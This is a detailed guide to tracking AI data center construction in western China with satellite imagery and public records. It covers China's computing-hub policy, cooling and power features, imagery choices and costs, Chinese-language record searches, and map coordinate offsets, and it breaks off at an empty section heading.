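# Open-source satellite monitoring of data center construction in western China

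## What is being built in western China, and what can be seen from above

Open-source satellite monitoring of data centers means following the construction of large computing sites with satellite images that anyone can buy or download, along with government filings, company statements and press reports. A data center is one or more buildings that house servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Since 2021 the Chinese government has steered new data centers toward inland provinces, and some of these sites now hold tens of thousands of specialized AI chips. Official announcements give capacities and opening dates for many of them. An analyst in another country can often use satellite images to check whether the announced buildings exist and whether anything is running in them.

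Five provinces come up repeatedly: Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Ningxia, Xinjiang and Qinghai. Only the first three are official national computing hubs.

### The Eastern Data Western Computing program

The policy behind the move inland is called Eastern Data Western Computing. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, announced national computing hubs in May 2021, as China Daily's *Computing hubs to boost digital strides* (2021) reported. By February 2022, the NDRC and three other agencies had finalized the list of eight hubs and ten clusters. A hub is a province or city region, and a cluster is a district within it where data centers are built.

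Xinhua's *China empowers green, digital future with mega data project* (2022) places four of the eight hubs in poorer regions with surplus energy: Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia. The other four are Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area, and Chengdu-Chongqing. Yicai Global's *China Gives Go-Ahead for Eight Computing Hubs, Mainly in Country's West* counts five western hubs and three eastern ones because Chengdu and Chongqing are also well inland. The program groups Chengdu-Chongqing with the coastal hubs, as a hub for work that needs a fast connection.

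The four poorer hubs have their clusters in Horinger, just south of Inner Mongolia's capital Hohhot; Gui'an New Area in Guizhou; Zhongwei, a city on the edge of the Tengger Desert in Ningxia; and Qingyang in Gansu. The other six clusters are Zhangjiakou near Beijing, the Qingpu area of Shanghai, Wuhu, Shaoguan, Chengdu's Tianfu New Area and Chongqing. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers*, a survey by the researcher Andrew Stokols, also names Ulanqab, a city between Hohhot and Zhangjiakou. The total is ten only if Ulanqab and Horinger count as one cluster.

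"Western" is a loose term here. Ulanqab is less than two hours from Beijing by high-speed train, and Guizhou is in the southwest, closer to Guangzhou than to the deserts the program's name suggests. Both places count as western chiefly because the central government included them in the Great Western Development campaign, which it launched in 1999 to narrow the gap between the interior and the coast.

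Local governments in western China were courting data centers before the national program began in 2021. Stokols (2025), in *Energy and AI Coordination in the 'Eastern Data Western Computing' Plan*, traces the program to Guizhou, where Li Zhanshu, a provincial leader who later became Xi Jinping's chief of staff, proposed Gui'an New Area in 2011. Guizhou offered data centers five-year tax exemptions, and Tencent, Huawei and Apple all built there. China Telecom also began work near Hohhot in 2011, and in 2016 Inner Mongolia adopted a strategy that copied Guizhou's. The 2021 program enlarged these sites and added newer ones such as Zhongwei and Qingyang.

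Its economic case rests on land and electricity. At the end of 2021, nearly 80 percent of China's 4.15 million server racks stood in eastern provinces, according to Sixth Tone's *Five Things to Know About China's Mega East-West Data Center Plan* (2022). The NDRC warned that those provinces were running short of land and energy, while the west had plenty, according to China Daily's *Western regions to gain computing power*. Inner Mongolia and Ningxia have wind and sun, and Guizhou has hydropower. Coal matters too, though official accounts emphasize renewables. Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang are among China's largest coal producers, and in 2022 data centers nationwide still ran mainly on coal power, with about 20 percent of their electricity coming from green sources. Cool air also lowers electricity costs because servers need less cooling. Zhongwei's average annual temperature is 8.8 degrees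 Celsius.

Because distance adds delay, the program planned to send inland only work that can wait, such as offline analysis and backup. For a while there was too little of this work, and in 2021 western data centers used only 30 to 40 percent of their capacity, compared with roughly two thirds in the east. AI made remote sites more practical, because a model can be trained anywhere with enough power and even a chatbot loses little by being far from its users. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* gives an example in which a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel 2,500 kilometers, while a model takes on the order of ten seconds to write a thousand words.

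Companies can still build data centers in provinces outside the list of hubs, though they give up local government incentives, according to Sixth Tone. The official 2023 list of green telecom sites, *国家绿色数据中心先进经验与典型案例之一*, includes a data center in Qinghai from each of China's three big state telecom companies. Xinjiang is connected to the program indirectly, through Chongqing. In June 2026 Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), a plan for the Chongqing hub, encouraged companies to help build a Chongqing computing base in Xinjiang, with clusters of ten thousand chips or more. So a large data center in Qinghai or Xinjiang is not in itself a sign of anything secret or irregular.

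### The parts of an AI data center

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing for AI, defines an AI data center as one or more nearby buildings that share a hardware owner or an operator and run hardware specialized for AI. The buildings need not be networked together, and as a rule of thumb they can be up to 10 kilometers apart.

These buildings use an unusual amount of power in a small space. Servers stand in racks, cabinets a little over two meters tall. A rack in an ordinary data center commonly draws about 10 kilowatts, while one of Nvidia's current AI racks, with 72 chips, draws more than 100. Air conditioning cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid runs through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes its heat to water, which flows out of the server rooms. The heat usually leaves the site through one of two machines. A cooling tower exposes warm water to the air and lets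 some of it evaporate. An air-cooled chiller blows air over coils filled with refrigerant and loses much less water. Both stand on the roof or beside the walls and have fans on top. A tower has a few large fans, while a chiller has many small ones.

From above, an analyst can see the data halls, which are large, flat-roofed and often pale, and the cooling plant around them. Backup generators, mostly diesel, appear as rows of plain rectangles without fans. The substation steps grid voltage down for the site. In the United States it looks like a gray yard full of metal frames and transformers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that in China it is often inside a separate building, which can be identified by the cables coming out of it. Roads, fences and car parks are also visible.

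Satellite images of a building's cooling equipment reveal more about its use than images of the building itself. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a campus with three zones of nearly identical three-story halls. Cooling towers crowd the roofs in the south and west zones. In the north zone, one roof had three towers and some small chillers, and the neighboring roof had no cooling equipment that they could see. They concluded that the north zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left it out of their estimate.

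Satellite images don't show a data center's chips, the network that connects them, the tenant or the workload. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes one partial exception, since images taken before the roof goes on may show how the floor is laid out for racks. Otherwise the evidence has to come from people and documents. A data center executive told Stokols in 2024 that his firm had a subsidiary in Qingyang, probably used for training AI models on Nvidia chips that US export rules restrict. Tenants are often hard to identify too. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), which covers one of the largest AI sites in China, says only that the chips there "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Even in Epoch AI's mostly American database, about a quarter of the entries name no user, and some of the named users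 are labeled "speculative".

### Units of power and computing

Analysts measure a data center by how much electricity it can draw and how much computing it can do. Each measure has versions that are easy to confuse.

IT power is the electrical capacity, in megawatts (MW), available to servers and network equipment. Facility power also includes cooling, lighting and conversion losses. Facility power divided by IT power is the peak power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is typically between 1.2 and 1.4. In an example from Epoch AI, a site in Texas with 206 MW of IT power has 288 MW of facility power, a ratio of 1.4. A press report of "a 300 MW data center" could therefore mean 300 MW of IT power or as little as 214 MW.

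The PUE figures in Chinese official documents average energy use over a period, often a year, so they are lower than the peak ratio, which has to cover the hottest days. China Unicom's Qinghai site, for example, reported 1.16 for 2023. Data centers also use less power than their capacity, on average 60 to 80 percent of it according to Epoch AI.

For computing, the common yardstick is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses it to add up chips of different makes and generations. One H100 performs 1.979 quadrillion such operations per second, and a quadrillion operations per second is a petaflop, so

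H100e = petaflops at 8-bit precision ÷ 1.979

Chinese officials usually measure computing capacity in petaflops, which they write as "P", and often leave out the precision. The Chongqing Municipal Government aims for 100,000 P of AI computing by 2027, but the document setting this target does not specify the precision. The target equals about 50,500 H100e if it refers to 8-bit operations, or about 101,000 H100e if it refers to 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs at half the speed.

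The amount of computing per megawatt also varies between sites. Huawei's AI buildings at Horinger have an estimated 81,000 H100e on 170 MW of IT power, or roughly 480 per megawatt. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world, has about 1,475,000 on 1,246 MW, or close to 1,200 per megawatt. Export controls keep the most efficient chips away from Huawei, so a megawatt in Inner Mongolia provides well under half as much computing. The Horinger estimate is uncertain, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e according to Cottier and Bye.

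### Five stages of a project

A data center passes through five stages, and a capacity figure means little until the reader knows which one it describes.

| Stage | What has happened | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | A company or government has stated a plan | Press releases, state media, signing ceremonies |
| Approved | Authorities have cleared the project | Local filings and permits |
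| Built | The building is structurally complete | Satellite images |
| Equipped | Servers and chips are in place, after the work known as fit-out | Company disclosures, purchase records |
| Operating | The machines are running | Turning fans, vapor above cooling towers, parked cars |

Most errors about Chinese capacity probably come from reading a number from one row as if it belonged to a lower one. The rows are far apart at Horinger, where a careless writer could attach any of several numbers to "Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia". Cottier and Bye's model of the cooling plant gives 286 MW of IT power for the four finished AI buildings. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the database entry for the same campus, gives 170 MW. The two figures are compatible because the lower one leaves out a building that has yet to start up and allows for empty racks, since only about 76 percent of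 the racks in the district reportedly hold equipment. The entry also projects 351 MW for early 2028, when a further building should open, and mentions an unconfirmed report of as many as 50 buildings in a second phase.

The building that has yet to start up looked structurally complete in satellite images in June 2026. The local government recorded its acceptance filing around September 23, and Epoch AI allows three more months for fit-out. That puts the start of operation in late December, about half a year after the building looked finished from above.

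Companies also blur the stages of construction, sometimes to their advantage. In April 2025 Khazna, a data center builder in the United Arab Emirates, declared the steel structures of its Ajman site complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this claim with an image from eighteen days earlier, in which the foundations were still unfinished. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but the site's opening had also slipped, from mid-2025 to December 2026 for a first phase.

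Investment figures show the same problem, though less precisely. In 2022, an official at an NDRC-affiliated center expected the hubs and clusters to draw 400 billion yuan of investment a year. By August 2024, two and a half years later, total investment had reached a little over 200 billion yuan, according to Stokols. His earlier tally of announced projects came to almost 300 billion yuan, but he cautioned that some of them had not broken ground.

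### Who does this work in public

Epoch AI runs the largest open database, which *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) launched with 13 American sites. It now covers 99 sites in several countries, with power estimates based largely on cooling equipment. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organization that has long analyzed images of nuclear facilities, has published a guide to what images of data centers can and cannot show. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, also uses satellite images, but sells its model to companies instead of publishing it. Journalists supply both pictures and leads. For example, a New York Times report first pointed Epoch AI to a group of Amazon data centers in Mississippi. Independent researchers such as Stokols map the Chinese clusters from news reports and corporate announcements, a slow method that finds projects long before there is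 anything to photograph.

Much of the interest in these sites is in whether they are part of a concentrated state effort or separate commercial projects. The Chinese government picks the hubs and sets targets, and it intends to link public computing centers nationwide by 2028 under a plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, that describes itself as "market-led, government-promoted". Companies, including state-owned ones, build for their own needs and for paying customers. What scale, speed and pattern of construction would indicate that the state was concentrating a large share of China's AI chips on one developer or training program, rather than that many firms were building where power is cheap?

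## Choosing satellite images: sensors, resolution, price and weather

Free satellite images are blurry, but they can show that a field has become a building site. Sharper images cost money and are useful mainly for identifying the equipment around a building. An analyst following ten or twenty data center campuses can't afford a sharp image of each one every week, and mostly doesn't need one. Sharpness is usually measured by resolution, the length of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller number means a sharper image.

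| Imagery | Pixel size | How often | Cost | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | Every 5 days | Free | When clearing began, whether a roof is on |
| Google Earth archive | Varies, often under 1 m | Irregular | Free | Layout, earlier state of the site |
| PlanetScope | 3–4 m | Almost daily | Paid | The week in which something changed |
| Pléiades Neo, WorldView-3 | About 30 cm | To order | Paid | Type and number of cooling units, generators |
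| Sentinel-1 radar | About 10 m | Every 6–12 days | Free | Whether a building is going up under cloud |
| Landsat thermal | 100 m | Every 8–16 days | Free | Whether a large site has warmed over the years |
| HotSat-2 thermal | 3.5 m | To order | Paid | Which equipment is warm |
| VIIRS night lights | About 500 m | Nightly | Free | Whether a remote site is lit |

### Free images for dating changes

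Sentinel-2, a European satellite program, revisits the same place every five days, according to Friedland (2026). Its pixels are 10 meters wide, so a data hall 200 meters long and 60 wide covers 20 by 6 pixels, which is enough to notice a new roof. A cooling fan five meters across is half a pixel wide, too small to make out. Epoch AI therefore uses Sentinel-2 for land clearing and new buildings, and sharper images for everything on the roof.

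Khazna's Ajman site shows the limits of Sentinel-2 images. The company announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground there. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before showed the outline of the site and a dark line across the soil, and the Federation of American Scientists accepted the claim on that evidence. Only a sharper Google Earth image from a month later showed that the line was a road under construction.

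Google Earth is the best free source of sharp images, but Google chooses the dates, and the images can be old. The Federation's 2026 guide shows Alibaba's campus at Zhangbei, near Beijing, in a Google Earth image from November 2024, while most of its American examples date from the second half of 2025. One campus is weak evidence about coverage of China, but an analyst should be ready for gaps of a year or more.

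### Paying for sharper images

The image resolution needed depends on the cooling equipment. The cooling towers at a Google site in Omaha have fans 5.5 meters across, which span 11 pixels at 50-centimeter resolution and 18 at 30-centimeter resolution. The fans on an air-cooled chiller are only about a meter wide, so each spans just two pixels at 50 centimeters. The Federation considers 50-centimeter resolution enough to identify most features of a data center, but says chiller fans are generally distinct only at resolutions finer than 30 centimeters.

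A resolution of 30 centimeters is close to the best that satellite companies sell. Friedland lists Airbus's Pléiades Neo at 0.30 meters and Vantor's WorldView-3 at 0.31. The WorldView-3 figure applies to black-and-white images, while the satellite's color images have pixels 1.24 meters wide. Suppliers merge the two, so the color of a small object on a roof is less reliable than its outline. These resolutions apply when the satellite points straight down. A slanted view is coarser and can hide equipment behind a wall, so the viewing angle is worth checking before buying an image.

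In the United States, analysts can get closer images from aircraft. Epoch AI uses aerial photographs, as well as video and thermal images from drones. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, photographs taken from a chartered plane showed 35 gas turbines, while the proposed permits covered 15. Foreign researchers can't charter a plane over Inner Mongolia, so 30-centimeter satellite images are the most detailed they can practically get there.

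According to the Federation, paid images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, depending on the place, resolution and supplier. A recent high-resolution image costs between a few hundred and several thousand dollars. Suppliers usually set a minimum area, so an image of a single building may cost as much as one of the whole campus.

A buyer can choose an existing image from an archive or pay for a new one, which is called tasking. Epoch AI does both, mostly through a reseller called SkyWatch. Archive images are usually cheaper, and a preview shows whether clouds cover the site. Tasking gives the buyer some control over the date, but the satellite may need several attempts in bad weather. Only archive images can show earlier stages of construction.

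### Radar, heat and night light

Ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and a clear sky. A radar satellite provides its own illumination, sending microwave pulses down at an angle and recording the echoes. The waves are a few centimeters long and pass through cloud. The satellite combines echoes from many points along its orbit to produce a sharper image, as if it had a much longer antenna. A new building looks bright because its walls and the ground in front of them form corners that reflect the pulse back to the satellite. Smooth pavement looks dark because it reflects the pulse away.

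Europe's Sentinel-1 provides free radar images at about the same scale as Sentinel-2, and companies such as ICEYE and Umbra sell images with pixels of around 25 centimeters. Radar images are grainy, and tall objects seem to lean toward the satellite, which makes fans hard to count. The Federation still lists radar as a subject for future research on data centers. Radar could show that a hall was built during a month of cloud, but it records shape and texture, not temperature, so it doesn't directly indicate load, the power the site is drawing.

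Thermal sensors look more promising because nearly all the electricity that servers use ends up as heat, but they measure how warm a surface is, not how much heat leaves the site. Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and at ordinary temperatures one extra degree Celsius increases the total by about 1.3 percent. Fans blow most of a data center's heat away as warm air or vapor, and clear air gives off little radiation at the wavelengths these sensors use. Sunshine on the roof can easily hide the rest of the heat.

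Free thermal images are also coarse. *Downscaling land surface temperature data using edge detection* (2026) gives resolutions of 100 meters for Landsat and 70 meters for ECOSTRESS, another NASA instrument. In a Landsat image of a data center in Atlanta, Friedland (2025) found that the building was visibly warmer than its surroundings. But a large roof next to trees would probably look warm even if the building were empty.

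The most careful trial separated these effects at a 12 MW data center in Pando, Uruguay. The Uruguayan news outlet Amenaza Roboto, whose investigation the Pulitzer Center published in 2026, compared Landsat temperatures from 2000–2013, before construction, with those from 2017–2025, when the site was running, and used two nearby industrial buildings as controls. The site had become 2.1°C warmer relative to its surroundings. About 0.2°C of that was a background trend, and most of the rest came from replacing vegetation with roofs and pavement. Running the servers and their cooling added only 0.32°C.

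A more widely reported study, *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues, 2026), examined thousands of data centers outside dense cities and found an average temperature rise of about 2°C after they opened. Critics objected that it did not separate server heat from the effect of new roofs and paving, and in Pando changes to the land accounted for more than four fifths of the warming that remained once the background trend was removed. The 2026 study's 500-meter grid is also too coarse to isolate most buildings. The Pando method is better, but it needed more than 32,000 readings over 25 years to detect a third of a degree of warming at one site, so an analyst can't use it to determine whether a hall in Ningxia started up last month.

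Sharper thermal images might show which parts of a site are active. SatVu (2025), a London company, released a 3.5-meter-resolution thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, and said that it distinguished active parts of the site from dormant ones. The release described "near-real-time activity" but gave no estimate in megawatts. The image also wasn't very recent. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* noted that it came from HotSat-1, whose camera had since failed, and that SatVu then had no satellite in orbit.

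Its successor, HotSat-2, launched in March 2026 and began commercial operations in June. SatNow's *SatVu Begins Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Imaging Satellite* reports that SatVu detected heat at a Cuban oil refinery two days before an official announcement. SatVu's sensor design covers about 16 square kilometers per scene, enough for most campuses, and works at night, when sunlight does not interfere.

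*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for buildings that stay at nearly the same temperature day and night, because data center chips run constantly. It rates thermal detection of working data centers as highly feasible within a year, though this rating is based on judgment rather than a test.

None of these thermal trials compared an image with a meter reading, so none has shown that a satellite can measure a data center's load. A convincing test would need several sites with known hourly power use and repeated images on calm nights. For now, a thermal image can show that one piece of equipment is warm and the one beside it is not.

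In an unusual case, exhaust gases have come closer to tracking power use. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used TEMPO, a NASA instrument, to follow emissions from the gas plant that supplies Colossus 2. Emissions rose as the plant ramped up, reaching levels far higher than its permit implied. The method depends on a power plant that serves one data center, and TEMPO's hourly coverage is of the contiguous United States, not China. Many campuses in western China take power from the grid, where a coal plant's exhaust can't be assigned to one customer.

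Night-light images show even less about servers. The VIIRS sensors that NASA uses record them at about 1:30 a.m. local time. The economists Dany Bahar and Greg Wright studied nearly 800 American data centers. In an interview for Straight Arrow's *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact*, Wright described a "massive increase" in light confined to one dot. Most of that light presumably comes from outdoor lamps, and a floodlit construction site can be bright before any chips are installed. A new dot in an empty desert is therefore only a reason to look more closely.

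### Cloud, snow and dust

Guizhou is the hardest of the five provinces to photograph. Its capital, Guiyang, gets roughly 1,100 hours of sunshine a year, about a quarter of all daylight hours, while Hohhot in Inner Mongolia gets around 2,800. If sunshine is a fair guide to a clear view, each Sentinel-2 pass has a one-in-four chance of success over Guiyang. Over six passes in a month, the chance of at least one clear image is

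1 − 0.75⁶ ≈ 82 percent

The same calculation for Hohhot gives more than 99 percent. Cloud tends to come in long spells, so Guizhou's true odds are worse than calculated, especially in winter. An analyst monitoring Guizhou should check Sentinel-1 every month and try to buy sharp images in late summer, when sunshine is most frequent.

Inner Mongolia has clearer skies, but low sun and snow make winter images harder to interpret. At Horinger in late December, the sun is about 23 degrees above the horizon at 10:30 in the morning, around when many imaging satellites pass. A hall 20 meters tall then casts a shadow 47 meters long, compared with less than 10 in June. The shadow helps in estimating the building's height, but it can hide a row of generators on the north side. Snow hides the edge of cleared land and makes roofs blend into the ground. Analysts can avoid mistaking a thaw for construction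 by comparing images from the same month in different years.

Snow affects night-light images too, because it reflects moonlight back to the sensor. The World Bank also warns that one of the main night-light datasets has gaps from June to August in northern countries, so a missing summer month doesn't mean that a site went dark.

The Gobi and the other deserts of the northwest are easier to monitor because skies are often clear and fresh earthworks stand out where there were few tracks before. Spring is harder because dust storms blur images and leave pale roofs the same color as the gravel around them. Autumn is a better time to buy a high-resolution image, and radar can help distinguish a dusty roof from bare ground.

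### Limits on access

Governments have restricted commercial satellite images twice in the past two years, both times because of a war. In March 2025 the United States briefly suspended Ukrainian accounts on a government platform that distributes Maxar's images. In April 2026 Planet Labs, which operates PlanetScope, said it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict region (Shakil 2026, Reuters). The US government had asked all suppliers to do so voluntarily, according to an email to customers quoted in the Free Press Journal. The measure applied retroactively from March 9 and replaced a 14-day delay. Planet expected it to last until the conflict ended, according to Ynet's *Planet Labs halts Iran war imagery indefinitely*.

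Western China was outside both restrictions. A crisis between the United States and China could change that when demand for the images was highest. The cheapest protection is to buy a baseline image of each campus early, keep copies of free images and avoid depending on one supplier.

### A monthly plan for ten campuses

In this example, an analyst follows four campuses in Inner Mongolia, two each in Guizhou and Ningxia, and one each in Qinghai and Xinjiang. Each campus fits in a square five kilometers on a side, or 25 square kilometers. Archive images cost $20 per square kilometer and new ones cost $80. Both prices are planning figures within the Federation's range, not quotes.

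In the first week of the month, the analyst spends at most a day reviewing the free images, about six Sentinel-2 passes for each campus plus radar for Guizhou. In the second week, the analyst searches the archives for images of campuses that have changed and buys three. The analyst then orders one new image of a campus that has no recent archive image and where a roof has recently closed or an official claim needs checking. In the last week, the analyst compares the purchased images with earlier ones and records what changed.

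| Item | Price each | Per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free optical, radar and thermal images | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Three archive images | $500 | $1,500 | $18,000 |
| One new image | $2,000 | $2,000 | $24,000 |
| Reserve for paid radar or thermal images | – | $500 | $6,000 |
| Total | – | $4,000 | $48,000 |

Baseline images of all ten campuses add $5,000 in the first year. The plan buys 48 sharp images a year after that. Twenty of them cover each campus twice, about six months apart, so that quiet sites are still checked. The other 28 can be used wherever the free images show activity. Tasking a new image of every campus every month would cost $240,000 a year, and some of those orders would probably still fail during a Guizhou winter.

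## Finding a site and confirming that it is a data center

Analysts usually start looking for a data center in documents and turn to satellite images later. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can find even very large sites from images alone, because the buildings may look too generic. Images of large areas are also expensive. Horinger County in Inner Mongolia covers about 3,400 square kilometers, so at $20 per square kilometer, archive images of the whole county would cost $68,000. Documents can narrow the search to a single industrial park for free, and images of a 25-square-kilometer park would cost $500.

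### Searching in Chinese

A large building project in China leaves records with several government offices, and each kind of record has a standard name that can be used as a search term.

| Record | Search term | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Project filing | 项目备案 | Owner, address, planned size |
| Energy review | 节能审查 | Expected electricity use |
| Environmental review | 环境影响评价, or 环评 for short | Site plan, coordinates, generators |
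| Tender and award notices | 招标公告, 中标公告 | Equipment, buyer, contractor |
| Completion acceptance filing | 竣工验收备案 | Which building is finished |
| Government work report | 政府工作报告 | Projects that local leaders consider important |

A good query combines one of these terms with a place and a type of facility. The general word for a data center is 数据中心, and officials usually call an AI data center 智算中心, an "intelligent computing center". To find energy reviews of AI data centers in Horinger, one can search for 和林格尔 智算中心 节能审查. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, counts 633 hyperscale and large data centers in China in 2023 but only 60 for intelligent computing, so the narrower term excludes many ordinary sites. Searching for both terms is useful because an operator may add AI chips to a site that it registered years ago as a plain data center.

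In the United States, Epoch AI gets the number and size of backup generators from air quality permits. Chinese records are less uniform, but an analyst who can't find a data center's environmental review may find the one for its substation. A new substation of 110 kilovolts or more normally needs its own review, and the standard form has a space for coordinates.

Tenders and contracts sometimes describe equipment that satellites cannot see, though a tender shows only that someone intended to buy it. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found references to American and Taiwanese technology across data center projects in Xinjiang government documents from 2024 and 2025. A 2024 contract for a vocational school specified processors, graphics cards and facial recognition hardware. The chips were below the threshold for US export controls on AI chips, and the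 purpose was surveillance of students, so a "data center project" in Xinjiang may have little to do with training large models. The 2025 reports of planned Nvidia-equipped sites also relied on tender documents and filings, according to Wccftech's *Chinese AI Firms Plan Massive Domestic Data Centers*.

### Blocked websites and company databases

Many of these records are hard to open from abroad. In *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, Brussee (2026) tested all 13,508 official Chinese government websites in November 2025 from home internet connections in Shanghai and 13 places outside mainland China. About 91 percent of the sites loaded normally from Shanghai, 66 percent from Hong Kong and 65 percent from Taiwan. Fewer than half loaded normally from each of the other places.

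Roughly 10 percent of the sites explicitly blocked foreign visitors, while 38 to 40 percent of foreign requests timed out, which Brussee attributes mostly to poor connections into China. The deliberate blocks are concentrated in certain places, and departments of the Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang governments use them. A page that fails to load is therefore weak evidence that someone is hiding a project. The analyst can try again through a Hong Kong connection, look for an archived copy or search for the same notice on another government site.

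Saving a copy of each source on the day of discovery is also sensible. After a 2022 United Nations report used Chinese government websites to document abuses in Xinjiang, authorities removed several of the sources and later reposted them without the sensitive parts.

Company registries matter because a data center's legal owner is often a local subsidiary with an unfamiliar name. Bloomberg (2023) reported that users outside mainland China had lost access to the large company databases Qichacha and Tianyancha, and to corporate registry data from the financial data provider Wind. investingLive, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, said patents and procurement documents were also restricted. Access has partly returned. Later in 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that Qichacha would open an overseas version with the same types of data, starting with business customers in Singapore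 and Hong Kong.

Some tender records come from the Central Government Procurement Centre, which keeps a database of many government tenders, according to Chambers' *International Fraud and Asset Tracing 2025* (2025). But a central database won't cover everything that a county or a private company buys. The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* found that overseas researchers kept working after the restrictions on Chinese data, so the restrictions seem to make research harder without preventing it.

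### From a town to a building

Once the documents point to a town or park, the analyst compares free Sentinel-2 images from before and after the announced start date to find newly cleared land. VNET, a Chinese data center operator, announced a signing ceremony with the Ulanqab city government in March 2024. Epoch AI found that land clearing for the campus began late that month. Someone who knew only the city and the date could have compared images from February with images from April or May and narrowed the search to a few cleared plots.

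Epoch AI did something similar in Mississippi, where a press report had placed new Amazon data centers in Madison County. The researchers scanned the county for a large area of freshly cleared land, zoomed in on the buildings and recognized a design they had seen at an Amazon site in Indiana. If such a search fails, they use AI tools to look for an address in permits and other documents. Searching around a known site can also turn up others. While studying a Meta data center in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park.

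Comparing designs works less reliably in China, even for a single company. Epoch AI considers a building at Huawei's Wuhu campus similar enough to one at Horinger to help forecast when the Horinger building will open, but Huawei's largest data center, in Guizhou, looks nothing like them. AFP's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026) describes a cluster of European-style buildings with a clock tower and an arched bridge, recognizable as a data center by its low, permanent hum. An analyst looking for big flat roofs could easily mistake it for a housing development or a theme park.

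A sharp image is worth buying only after these steps have narrowed the search to one or two plots. Before ordering it, the analyst should check that the coordinates are in the right system.

### The offset in Chinese maps

China requires approved map services to use GCJ-02, a coordinate system designed to shift each point by an amount that depends on its location. Satellite images and GPS receivers use WGS-84, so a GCJ-02 position plotted on a satellite image usually lands 100 to 700 meters from the real place. Geoawesome's *Why is China messing with our GPS coordinates?* gives a maximum shift of 500 meters east, west, north or south, and two such shifts can combine into a longer diagonal one.

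The official algorithm is secret, but programmers have published code that reproduces it closely. In Ulanqab, this code gives a shift of about 610 meters east and 200 meters north, or about 640 meters in total. In Gui'an, the main data center area in Guizhou, the shift is about 370 meters east and 380 meters south. An analyst therefore can't measure the shift in one province and apply it in another.

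An error of this size can put a pin on another company's building. Baxtel's *Alibaba*, a page in a commercial directory of data centers, lists UCloud buildings between 370 and 580 meters from one of Alibaba's buildings in Ulanqab, and Kuaishou buildings starting at about 820 meters. Directory entries like these need checking, but the distances show how crowded the park is. If an analyst plots Alibaba's address without converting it, the pin may land on a UCloud building, which would still pass every visual test for a data center.

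The published code converts satellite coordinates into Chinese ones. To go the other way, the analyst guesses the true position and corrects the guess. If *f* is the conversion, *g* the Chinese position and *w* the current guess at the satellite position, then

new *w* = *w* − (*f*(*w*) − *g*)

The first guess is *g* itself. Because the shift barely changes over a few hundred meters, one round usually reduces the error to a meter or two, and another round or two makes it negligible.

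Baidu Maps adds a second shift on top of the GCJ-02 shift, so a Baidu position in Ulanqab plotted without conversion lands more than a kilometer from its true location. In China, Google Maps shows streets in GCJ-02 and satellite images in WGS-84, so the roads on the map don't line up with the roads in the images. Google Earth's images are in WGS-84 and can serve as the reference. For a quick check, an analyst can find a road junction near the site on both layers, measure the gap and move the pin by the same distance.

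The student project *Design Studio* ran into these mismatches while mapping the data centers of Zhangjiakou, near Beijing. It also found that Google's maps sometimes blurred areas around data centers, and that Baidu's maps placed sites more accurately but gave little information about them. The project eventually combined maps, satellite images and policy documents.

### Three features together

Epoch AI identifies a modern AI data center by the combination of cooling equipment outside the building, a row of backup generators and a nearby substation. No single feature is enough, because factories also have cooling towers, hospitals have generators, and a substation may serve a whole town.

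| Lookalike | What it has in common | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | A large, flat, pale roof | Trucks and loading docks, with little other equipment outside |
| Factory | Cooling towers, a substation | Chimneys, tanks, pipes between buildings, piles of material |
| Cryptocurrency mine | Many fans, a large substation | Thin sheds or containers, usually without backup generators |
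| Battery storage | Rows of identical boxes, a substation | Boxes standing in the open with no large hall beside them |
| Solar inverter yard | Metal boxes and transformers | Boxes spread among solar panels |

Warehouses are the easiest to rule out once a site is finished. The Federation considers a large building with only trucks or loading areas around its edges to be probably a warehouse. A half-built data hall can look the same, so the analyst may have to wait until equipment is installed. The wait was short at VNET's campus, where chillers were in place in February 2025, before any of the five buildings had a complete roof.

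Factories are harder to rule out in Inner Mongolia and Xinjiang, where aluminum and polysilicon plants also use enormous amounts of electricity. The most useful clue is that a factory needs raw materials every day and has somewhere to store them, while a working data center receives little besides occasional deliveries of equipment and fuel.

Cryptocurrency mines resemble data centers most closely because they are also buildings full of computers. A miner loses only income when the power fails, so backup generators are rarely worth their cost. But a lack of generators is becoming a weaker sign of a mine. Epoch AI notes that backup capacity is sometimes far below a data center's peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI sites. A hall with heavy cooling and few generators could be either, and an analyst would need a document to tell which.

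### Enclosed substations

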